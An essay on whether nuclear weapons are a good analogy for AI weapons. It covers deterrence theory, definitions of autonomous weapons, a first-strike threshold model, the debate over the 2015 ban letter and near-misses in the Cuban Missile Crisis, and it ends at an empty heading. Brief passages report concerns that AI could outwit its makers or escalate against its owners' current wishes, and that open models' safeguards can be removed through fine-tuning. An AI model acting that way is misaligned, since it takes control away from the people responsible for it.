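# Nuclear Weapons as an Analogy for AI Weapons: Control, Predictability and Escalation

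## What nuclear weapons changed, and what an AI weapon is

Strategists, scientists and officials often compare military artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons, the technology that did most to change how great powers think about war. Both sides of the comparison are vaguer than they look. The nuclear side is more about the nuclear revolution, a thesis on what armed force is for, than about the size of an explosion. The AI side covers systems as different as a ship's gun that fires without an order and software that sorts drone footage for an intelligence analyst.

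### The nuclear revolution

The nuclear revolution is the thesis that nuclear weapons changed the purpose of military force from winning wars to averting them, because neither side could escape destruction. Its best-known wording comes from Bernard Brodie (1946), who wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* that the American military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars, but that from then on "its chief purpose must be to avert them."

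Brodie thought the bomb compressed the violence of war from years into days. He did not consider greater violence the essential change, since TNT and incendiaries could already destroy a city. He also saw no good reason to expect a specific defence against the bomb, so an attacker who had to fear retaliation would suffer far worse damage, even in victory, than Germany had just suffered in defeat. He thought no victory was worth that. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attacker, because a good chance of it, or a belief in a good chance, was enough.

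J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation, and he conceded that the bomb encourages attack when retaliation is in doubt. Deterrence therefore depends on what strategists later called a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have this capability, each remains vulnerable regardless of who strikes first.

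In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained the difference with the revolver of the Old West. It let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had reason to draw first. For missiles, he supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. On this arithmetic, two large arsenals can be more stable than two small ones, and missile submarines that nobody can find are reassuring even when they belong to the enemy. Schelling thought the calculation too simple to justify an arms race, but it shows why protecting weapons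 can matter more to peace than protecting people.

The nuclear revolution thesis describes the constraint that leaders faced better than the doctrine they actually adopted. *Introduction* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new military technologies, reports the historian Francis Gavin's point that the United States never truly accepted that an adversary's nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its Cold War planners tried to make a nuclear war winnable.

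### What counts as an AI weapon

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most widely used wording comes from the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition expressly includes weapons whose operator can override them but need not approve each shot (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

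The test for autonomy is the human's role in the attack, not the machine's sophistication, so the categories of autonomous weapons and AI weapons only partly overlap. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, qualifies as autonomous because in its automatic mode it tracks incoming missiles and fires at them without an order for each engagement. It did this decades before the current wave of machine learning. A drone with far better software doesn't qualify if a person has to choose every target.

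Even the American wording may not last. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A Senate bill, S. 4697, would count as autonomous any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on its own. Because of the "or", the definition would cover many weapons that only find a target and leave the shooting to a person.

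Most public debate instead uses the terms "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each use of force, and "human on the loop", meaning that a person supervises and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. The 2012 directive required a demanding senior review of new autonomous weapons, with some exemptions. It did not require a human in the loop for every weapon, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained, though many people assume that American policy does. The United States explicitly pledged to keep a human in the loop in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and that pledge applies to nuclear weapons.

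A decision-support system is software that analyses, predicts or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Project Maven, for example, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, runs computer-vision models for military intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. He also worries that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not know that such software shaped the information they see. The person making the decision may have little information beyond what the software supplied.

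The remaining case is AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. There is no confirmed modern example. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. How much the two statements conflict depends on what counts as decision-making, which neither defines.

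NC3 has long included some automation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites Oko, a Soviet warning system that used no machine learning and falsely reported an American attack in 1983. A modern replacement would learn from examples, and because there is no dataset of real nuclear attacks to train it on, engineers would have to simulate them.

### Control, predictability and escalation

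An AI weapon can resemble a nuclear weapon in one respect and not in another, so the analogy as a whole is too broad to test against cases. Separate questions about control, predictability and escalation are easier to test.

Control concerns who or what can cause a weapon's use, and who or what can stop it. Nuclear planners face the always/never problem: a weapon must always work when its owner authorises its use and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also fail and block a genuine order. Pre-delegation, which gives a subordinate or a machine advance authority to use the weapon, makes a response more certain but also increases the risk of an unwanted one.

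The same trade-off arises when an autonomous weapon loses its radio link. In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it must not attack targets that no authorised person had selected. That rule favours "never", but it also means that an enemy can stop the weapon from attacking new targets by jamming the link. A fully autonomous weapon would keep fighting while jammed, but nobody could call it off.

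A weapon is predictable if people can know beforehand how it will behave and what effects it will have. The frightening part of a nuclear warhead is its physical effects, but physicists can estimate many of these, and the warhead does not choose its target. Many autonomous weapons carry ordinary explosives, but it is uncertain what they will select as targets in conditions their designers never tested. Shanahan adds that several AI models working together may produce results that nobody programmed into any of them.

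The people who control nuclear weapons are not very predictable either, so it would be unfair to compare the machine with an ideal human. Schelling thought that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies the staff have finished, and that no government has a firm plan for every contingency.

A weapon makes escalation more likely if it raises the pressure to strike or the chance of a mistake. Escalation is deliberate when a leader means to widen or intensify a conflict and knows that the other side will see it that way. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to treat the act as escalation. For example, a navy might track an adversary's missile submarines to protect its own ships, while the adversary sees the first stage of a disarming attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from a malfunction,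 a mistake or an unauthorised act, such as an air-defence battery firing on an airliner.

Real cases can mix these. Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a risk of war that one does not fully control. He imagined a leader switching on a box with a roulette wheel inside. Each day until the enemy gave in, the wheel could land on the wrong number and start a total war. The leader would have created the risk on purpose, but nobody would have chosen the war itself.

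### When striking first looks better than waiting

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressed to start or escalate a war it does not want. Horowitz stresses that war is still possible under this condition, but only if someone intends it. Crisis stability is narrower and means that, during a confrontation, no side feels pressed to strike first for fear of being struck.

Schelling illustrates its absence with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, if only because the other has the same fear, so each has a reason to shoot first.

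A small model captures the choice. Set the value of no war at zero. A side loses A if it waits and the enemy strikes first, and it loses B if it strikes first itself, because some of the enemy's weapons survive and come back. It believes with probability p that the enemy will attack. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × A, and striking has a loss of B. Striking looks better when p × A is greater than B, which is to say when

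p > B/A.

Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His version allows any value for the no-war outcome and equals B/A when that value is zero.

Suppose A = 100 and B = 95. The enemy's retaliatory force is well protected, so striking first saves almost nothing, and the threshold is 0.95. A leader who thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack expects to lose 50 by waiting and 95 by striking, so the leader waits. Now suppose the enemy's force becomes easy to destroy, which lowers B to 40 and the threshold to 0.40. The same leader now strikes, expecting to lose 40 instead of the 50 expected from waiting. The leader would strike even at p = 0.45, despite believing that the enemy probably wouldn't attack.

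The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Making nuclear war more horrible therefore does not by itself calm a crisis. Adding weapons can also weaken deterrence. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A Soviet first strike could destroy them, so they would add little to the Soviet loss from striking first. But an American first strike that included them would do more damage, which would raise A for the Soviet Union and lower B for the United States, so both thresholds would fall.

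AI could change the same numbers without carrying a warhead. Horowitz describes drones and linked sensors that might follow mobile missile launchers and submarines closely enough to threaten a second-strike force, which would lower B for the side tracking them. But he notes that a launcher can drive away between the sighting and the strike, and that small underwater vehicles have trouble with power and communication. Faster detection of a real launch might also give leaders more time to think. He judges that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways, though he admits that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle this.

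The model's largest omission is that it treats p as a given number, even though one side's preparations increase the other side's fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears can multiply between two rational players. In the book's account, he found that worrying about the other's worries gave a player no reason to strike beyond the original danger, which is more reassuring than the burglar story suggests. In his numerical example, both players still preferred to wait if each had a known 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, but both attacked if that chance was 0.8.

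The spiral appeared when he made the players nervous rather than calculating, or gave them a fallible warning system. Such a system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error makes the other more likely. A side that grows more afraid will accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous, which gives its opponent reason to accept more false alarms too. Software that reads warning data belongs in this part of the theory, since the B/A formula doesn't account for it.

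Ellsberg called his own scheme at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and he listed ways deterrence could fail even when the estimates looked safe: the estimates might be wrong, circumstances might shift quickly, leaders might act on impulse, or subordinates might act without authority. The two-way choice also leaves out options between waiting and all-out attack, such as a blockade, a limited strike or a private offer. It has no term for a leader's revulsion at starting a nuclear war, unless one counts that as part of B. It also leaves out how long the leader has to decide. A leader with ten minutes, unlike one with two days, can't try to find out what p is and has to act on whatever number the warning system and the staff have supplied.

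## The claim that AI weapons repeat the nuclear revolution

Perhaps the best-known comparison of AI weapons with nuclear ones appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers released at an international AI conference on 28 July 2015. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, hosts the letter and lists 34,378 signatures. Most early signatories came from outside the field, with AI and robotics researchers making up 2,981 of the 20,171 names on a copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015).

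The signatories reported, without naming anyone, that others had called autonomous weapons "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms". Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, had already brought the comparison to the United Nations, citing Peter Singer's 2009 book *Wired for War*. But Heyns argued that autonomous weapons, unlike gunpowder and the bomb, would change who does the fighting as well as the weapons used. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots*, records that the heads of nearly 100 technology companies wrote that year only that such weapons "threaten to become" the third revolution. Lee (2021), in *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, made the claim without that qualification.

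The 2015 letter argued that autonomous weapons, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, were feasible "within years, not decades". If any major military power pushed ahead with them, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Because the weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, every significant military power would mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find them well suited to assassination or to killing members of one ethnic group. The signatories granted that robots might spare the owner's soldiers, but thought this would also make it easier to go to war.

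The point about raw materials weakens the nuclear comparison, and the signatories introduced it with the words "Unlike nuclear weapons". They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". A cheap weapon in the hands of a warlord creates nothing like the mutual deterrence behind Brodie's revolution, and a victim who can't tell who sent the quadcopter has nobody to retaliate against. Most of the precedents that the signatories cited for a ban weren't nuclear either. They named the agreements on chemical and biological weapons and on blinding lasers, along with the treaties against nuclear weapons in space. The letter therefore draws on nuclear history to suggest how large the change could be, but uses hardly any of the logic of deterrence.

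### The case for the comparison

Six months later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, made a better argument about the stakes. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) argued that autonomous weapons matter mainly because they are scalable, meaning that an owner can do more damage just by having more of them. A million Kalashnikovs can kill many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and fielding that many soldiers takes something close to a nation-state. A few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. On this view, the letter's comparison to rifles is a poor one because autonomous weapons do not each need a soldier to operate them.

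Russell called the result a new class of weapons of mass destruction, though he likened its destabilising effects to those of biological weapons, because it would shift power from states to terrorists and criminals. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million or more deaths, across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it in the near term, because production limits and cost made them uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction. Those constraints can change, but Russell's million-weapon attack was still a forecast, whereas Brodie was writing after Hiroshima.

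The comparison also rests on the possibility of a sudden shift in power. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expected a small lead in the quality of military AI to give a large advantage in battle, because a side that decides slightly faster and more accurately can win repeatedly. He thought this might reduce several great powers to one at unprecedented speed. Russell added that a software update or a successful hack could change the balance between robot-armed countries overnight. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945, and Payne expected the temptations of that period to return. A state that has the technology might blackmail others, and a state that fears a rival will get it might launch a preventive attack.

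Great-power rivalry is the easiest parallel to draw. Payne noted that the Pentagon had called AI a "third offset", a technology to make up for military weakness elsewhere, and that analysts describe nuclear weapons as the first offset. But Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that the rivalry between the United States and China is an arms race. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defence budget, and the real contest is over which armed forces can absorb the technology.

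Finally, strategists can already draw on deterrence theory. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman argues that no other body of strategic thought rivals it on mutual vulnerability, escalation and technological disruption. He recommends that people worried about AI read it, but selectively.

Payne listed five parallels between AI and nuclear weapons. Both need rare expertise, belong to a few states that work partly in secret, raise ethical and legal worries, could transform strategy quickly, and might have apocalyptic consequences. The secrecy parallel is weak even by his own account, since he goes on to describe university and company researchers eager to publish. His conclusion is unusual among people who draw the comparison, because he thought AI could be *more* revolutionary than the bomb. Nuclear weapons left decisions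 about risk and resolve to humans, with their fear and pride, and AI might not.

Payne's account of how AI would affect strategy also gives reason to doubt that it would bring a second nuclear revolution. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons work by threatening to punish an attacker, whereas ordinary defences work by denying the attacker success. Payne expected AI to favour the attacker because it would act fast and would lack the human tendency to value what one has above what one might gain, which helps defenders. He thought AI would make a successful first strike on a small nuclear arsenal more feasible. If so, it would weaken the mutual vulnerability on which the nuclear revolution rests. Rehman is less sure that the attacker gains, because AI can also help to hide weapons, for instance by feeding false images into a satellite's data or having underwater drones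 imitate a missile submarine.

Payne, who had written a book on AI and strategy, later sounded warier of the word "revolution". "There is always a revolution happening in strategic studies, isn't there?" he told the Carnegie Council (2021), adding that people have books to sell.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most critics object to treating AI as a whole like nuclear technology, which is a broader comparison than the one in the 2015 letter. Some of their objections are weaker when applied only to AI weapons.

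One objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, write that AI is "not a weapon at all". An armed quadcopter is a weapon, but the objection applies again when anyone tries to stop the quadcopter's parts from spreading. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and that the United States has used this distinction to build nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. They find no similar dividing line between civilian and military uses of AI. Software that steers a delivery drone around a building can also steer a bomb, and the engineer who wrote it may never learn how it was used.

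AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the technology. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Many models a generation behind the best were free to download, and users could cheaply remove their safeguards with a little further training. A government that wanted to restrict the technology would have to control both the companies that build it and everyone who already had a copy.

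The critics disagree about whether advanced chips are comparable to uranium. Klyman and Piliero think they are, because chips are a finite physical input without which nobody can build the most capable models. They say the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison. They cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's best chips into China, and they expect better algorithms and Chinese manufacturing to make access to chips even less of a constraint. The dispute matters less for autonomous weapons, because a drone that recognises vehicles needs far less powerful hardware than firms use to train their largest models. Even a perfect chip embargo would therefore not undermine the 2015 letter's point about raw materials.

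The missing threshold is a more serious difference for deterrence theory. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Rehman recalls that some senior American officials refused to believe it until they saw corroborating intelligence. He doubts that any similar evidence will reveal the first superintelligence, a system better than people at every intellectual task. His essay is mostly about superintelligence, but the problem is at least as bad for ordinary autonomous weapons. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire and one that doesn't can be the same aircraft with different software, so a photograph wouldn't distinguish them.

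Horowitz and Kahn argue that having even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. They allow that superintelligence might create an all-or-nothing advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Payne draws the same contrast. North Korea's rough arsenal can deter far stronger states, but the second-best combat algorithm may simply lose, and nobody can be sure before the fighting which algorithm is better.

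In terms of Ellsberg's critical risk, each side would then be guessing what it would lose by waiting and by striking. Payne expected such guesswork to encourage brinkmanship and miscalculation. Rehman sees the same danger but also a possible benefit, since a leader who can't tell whether a first strike would succeed may be less inclined to try one. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the leader's starting assumption. Nuclear history offers little guidance on that, because Cold War arms control rested on fairly detailed knowledge of the other side's arsenal.

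The effects of AI may also arrive more slowly than those of the bomb, whose power was visible to everyone within days of its first use. Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's view that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through a society. Scharre said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that AI might push the pace of war to the edge of what people can follow, and that this "might take several decades". Such a slow change could still be a revolution, but it would lack the shock of the bomb. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no comparable event involving AI has made governments agree on what they fear.

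Rehman's last contrast is that nuclear security "ultimately boils down to controlling people", through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires controlling the system, which might outwit its makers or go wrong when an enemy feeds it false data. This slightly overstates the difference, since engineers also had to keep warheads from going off by accident, but a warhead has no task to misunderstand. Payne describes how an AI weapon could misunderstand its task without being superintelligent. Commanders write rules of engagement before the fighting, but people often discover what they want from a war only once it has begun, so a machine that faithfully carries out the earlier wishes may escalate when its owners would have held back. Russell argued that a weapon fighting other autonomous weapons must vary its behaviour or lose, which makes it harder for its owner as well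 as the enemy to predict. Payne and Russell were reasoning about systems that did not yet exist, but the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 offer evidence from a real one.

### Useful despite the differences?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. She reviewed 43 scholarly works, which she found by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language texts that paired AI with nuclear terms, and then following up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory when discussing the analogy, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing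 law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

These rules favour researchers who already believe that nuclear history has lessons for AI, so the 43 works show how such people use the analogy but can't show how often it misleads. The rules also underrepresent part of the debate on autonomous weapons.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, and "the nuclear analogy" means something different in each. Some works study the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed attempts at international control. Others deal with international security and strategy. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, and most often takes as its model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The newest group looks at domestic safety regulation and borrows from the rules for nuclear power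 stations, which have little to do with weapons.

Her main argument is that the analogy is useful in three ways that don't require a close resemblance. It supplies concepts, it helps show what will not work, and it makes radical proposals respectable, because statesmen once took equally radical ones seriously. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a list of differences is enough to reject the analogy. But in each of the three categories, only some uses can hold up when the differences are large.

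It is easier to apply nuclear concepts to AI than nuclear conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The phrase can help people think about AI rivalry, but predicting that the threat would deter requires assuming that each side can see the other getting close to dominance, can hit the infrastructure that matters, and can do it in time. Rehman's point about thresholds bears on the first assumption. Hatz's other example is safer because it rests on stated assumptions that a reader can compare with AI directly. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines the security fears of a nuclear arms race with features of a race for patents, and found that spending on safety can raise the overall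 risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Whether a warning about AI relies on a similarity to the nuclear case or a difference from it depends on why the nuclear precedent failed. Researchers who reject an "IAEA for AI" often reason that inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software. As Hatz says, this argument relies on the difference. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused, on one reading because it saw a scheme to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. That inference holds only to the extent that the two rivalries are similar. Toby Ord's argument that AI secrets will leak, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, depends on the same similarity.

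The appeal to past boldness is the most modest of these arguments. Leaders once discussed surrendering nuclear technology to an international body, which shows that such an idea can get a hearing, but not that it would work or that it will get another hearing. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work is also in Hatz's sample, attribute leaders' openness to the idea from 1944 to 1951 partly to the bomb's spectacular impact, and AI may not have a similar impact.

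Copying nuclear policy for AI weapons requires the closest similarity between the two. Horowitz and Kahn call the non-proliferation regime an export cartel for nuclear materials, and a cartel's members must have something to withhold. The forecasts in the 2015 letter also depend on a similarity, but a narrower one. For the arms race it predicts to occur, governments would have to respond to a rival's drones roughly as they responded to a rival's nuclear bombs, whatever the drones are made of.

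Some claims that sound like analogies do not depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons. Payne, like Horowitz, considered underwater drones that track missile submarines. Deterrence theory applies directly to that case because the submarines carry nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues outline six ways in which AI in, around or aimed at nuclear forces could make escalation more likely, and they rate this a considerably greater danger than swarms of drones. Critics cannot answer that argument by showing that AI is unlike uranium; they need evidence about sensors, communications and the people who have to act on the information these provide.

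## The Cuban Missile Crisis: what went out of control in October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-known case of two nuclear-armed states coming close to war. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but in October 1962 their forces did several dangerous things that neither man had ordered, most of them on 27 October.

### The thirteen days

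Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba to improve the Soviet strategic position and to shield the island from another American invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Sherwin writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* that the crisis began for Kennedy on the morning of 16 October, when his national security adviser came to his bedroom to report that a high-altitude U-2 spy plane had photographed the missiles two days earlier.

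Kennedy and a small group of advisers, the ExComm, debated in secret until 22 October, when he announced on television a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a "quarantine". Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped short of the line. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would go. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The popular version, in which Kennedy refused the trade, comes from his aides' memoirs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

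### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo aboard. The US Navy knew that submarines were coming but did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

On 24 October the Navy issued a procedure for making submarines surface. American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and the submarine should then surface heading east. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the Soviet captains later told interviewers that they never received it. Kennedy knew about the signalling charges, having discussed them with his advisers at a meeting. John Peterson, an American officer in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men in the submarines.

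On 27 October a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* cornered one of the four submarines, B-59. Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-interception team on board, described the next hours in an account available in English in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. The explosions around the submarine went on for about four hours. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After an especially strong blast he lost his temper, shouted that the war might already have started, and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it. Then he consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

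Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in an interview that the greatest danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced (National Security Archive, 2022). In his account, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night, met searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft, and concluded that they were attacking him. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

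Arkhipov is known to have spoken publicly about the incident only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. His talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes twelve overflights and more than 300 cannon shells. One to three seconds before the first burst, the plane switched on searchlights that blinded everyone on the bridge, and the captain, Savitsky, could not give orders. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that if Savitsky had dived on instinct, nobody below would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been aiming at them.

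Arkhipov did not discuss the nuclear torpedo or his own role. He was angry at a newspaper for revealing the story, which he thought was part of a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. But Ketov was not on B-59, and Orlov was aboard but did not witness the exchange on the tower.

It is also unclear whether Savitsky had the authority to fire. The National Security Archive says that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. B-59's hull had not been holed, so by that account firing would have exceeded Savitsky's orders. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says that the officers were supposed to check with Moscow first, which would have been difficult from a diesel submarine under attack. Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who published Orlov's account, also spoke of "unauthorized"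 use. In the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, he says Savitsky was the only one of the four captains to consider it.

Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* gives the opposite account, saying that the crew had advance permission to launch and that Arkhipov's refusal was enough to block the launch under Soviet rules. Leys relies on a 2017 newspaper article for both points. Orlov mentions a consultation but no formal veto. The only rule that Arkhipov quotes covers conventional weapons, which a captain could use on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under attack.

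If Soviet rules required Arkhipov's consent, a safeguard worked as designed. If they didn't, much depended on the fact that Arkhipov, who was chief of staff of the whole brigade, happened to be aboard that submarine and not one of the other three.

Historians draw very different conclusions from this material. Savranskaya's *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) draws on eyewitness interviews, Russian books and declassified documents from both sides. She concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet captains to contemplate more than once using nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes a passage in which she says the US Navy would probably have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear depth charges.

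Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared the nine published accounts of the confrontation and found that they often contradict one another. He concluded that no one on board should be remembered as the man who saved the world, and that luck did not bring about the peaceful ending. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), also calls the story contradictory oral history, and agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

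Written records from 1962 settle only part of the dispute. American deck logs confirm that destroyers dropped practice charges and that B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October. A helicopter crew's sonar picked up the sound of hatches slamming after the charges went off. But no American could have recorded what Savitsky said. The captains' draft report, from December 1962, does not mention any incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the captains meant to hide it. The omission would also make sense if Savitsky shouted something in a rage and nobody took it seriously.

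Two more officers from B-59 have since supported part of Orlov's account. They are the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, and Anatoly Leonenko, who was responsible for the torpedo launchers. According to Peace News's summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, both say that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and then changed his mind. The order is therefore fairly well supported, although the men gave their accounts decades later and could have influenced each other. There is much less evidence that Savitsky would have gone through with a launch.

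### Two spy planes on one day

On the same day a Soviet missile battery shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Moscow had not ordered the attack. Two Soviet generals in Cuba gave the order after they failed to reach their commander, Issa Pliyev. They knew the plane had photographed Soviet positions, they expected an American attack, and they had only minutes before the plane left Cuban airspace. DeLanzo's *Managing the Next Great Power Crisis* lists the shootdown among acts by subordinates and allies that could have widened the conflict.

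Nothing at the lower level stopped this incident, so it was up to Kennedy to prevent further escalation. Earlier in the week, he and his advisers had agreed that if a U-2 was lost, they would probably bomb the missile site responsible. Some of them now mistook the shootdown for a deliberate step by Khrushchev, which was a reasonable guess because it came on the day Moscow raised its demands for a settlement. Kennedy had hours to decide, unlike the generals in Cuba, and he chose to wait.

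A different U-2 had meanwhile flown into Soviet airspace by mistake. Captain Charles Maultsby had set out from Alaska towards the North Pole to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he ended up over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet far east. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him and American fighters to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, which their pilots could physically fire.

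Nobody in authority had chosen to send a plane over the Soviet Union that day. Soviet air-defence commanders could see an American military aircraft but did not know its purpose, and they had roughly an hour to decide what it was. Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach it, and the two sides' fighters never met. Maultsby turned back, ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in Alaska. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, and Kennedy apologised.

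### The warheads that Washington did not know about

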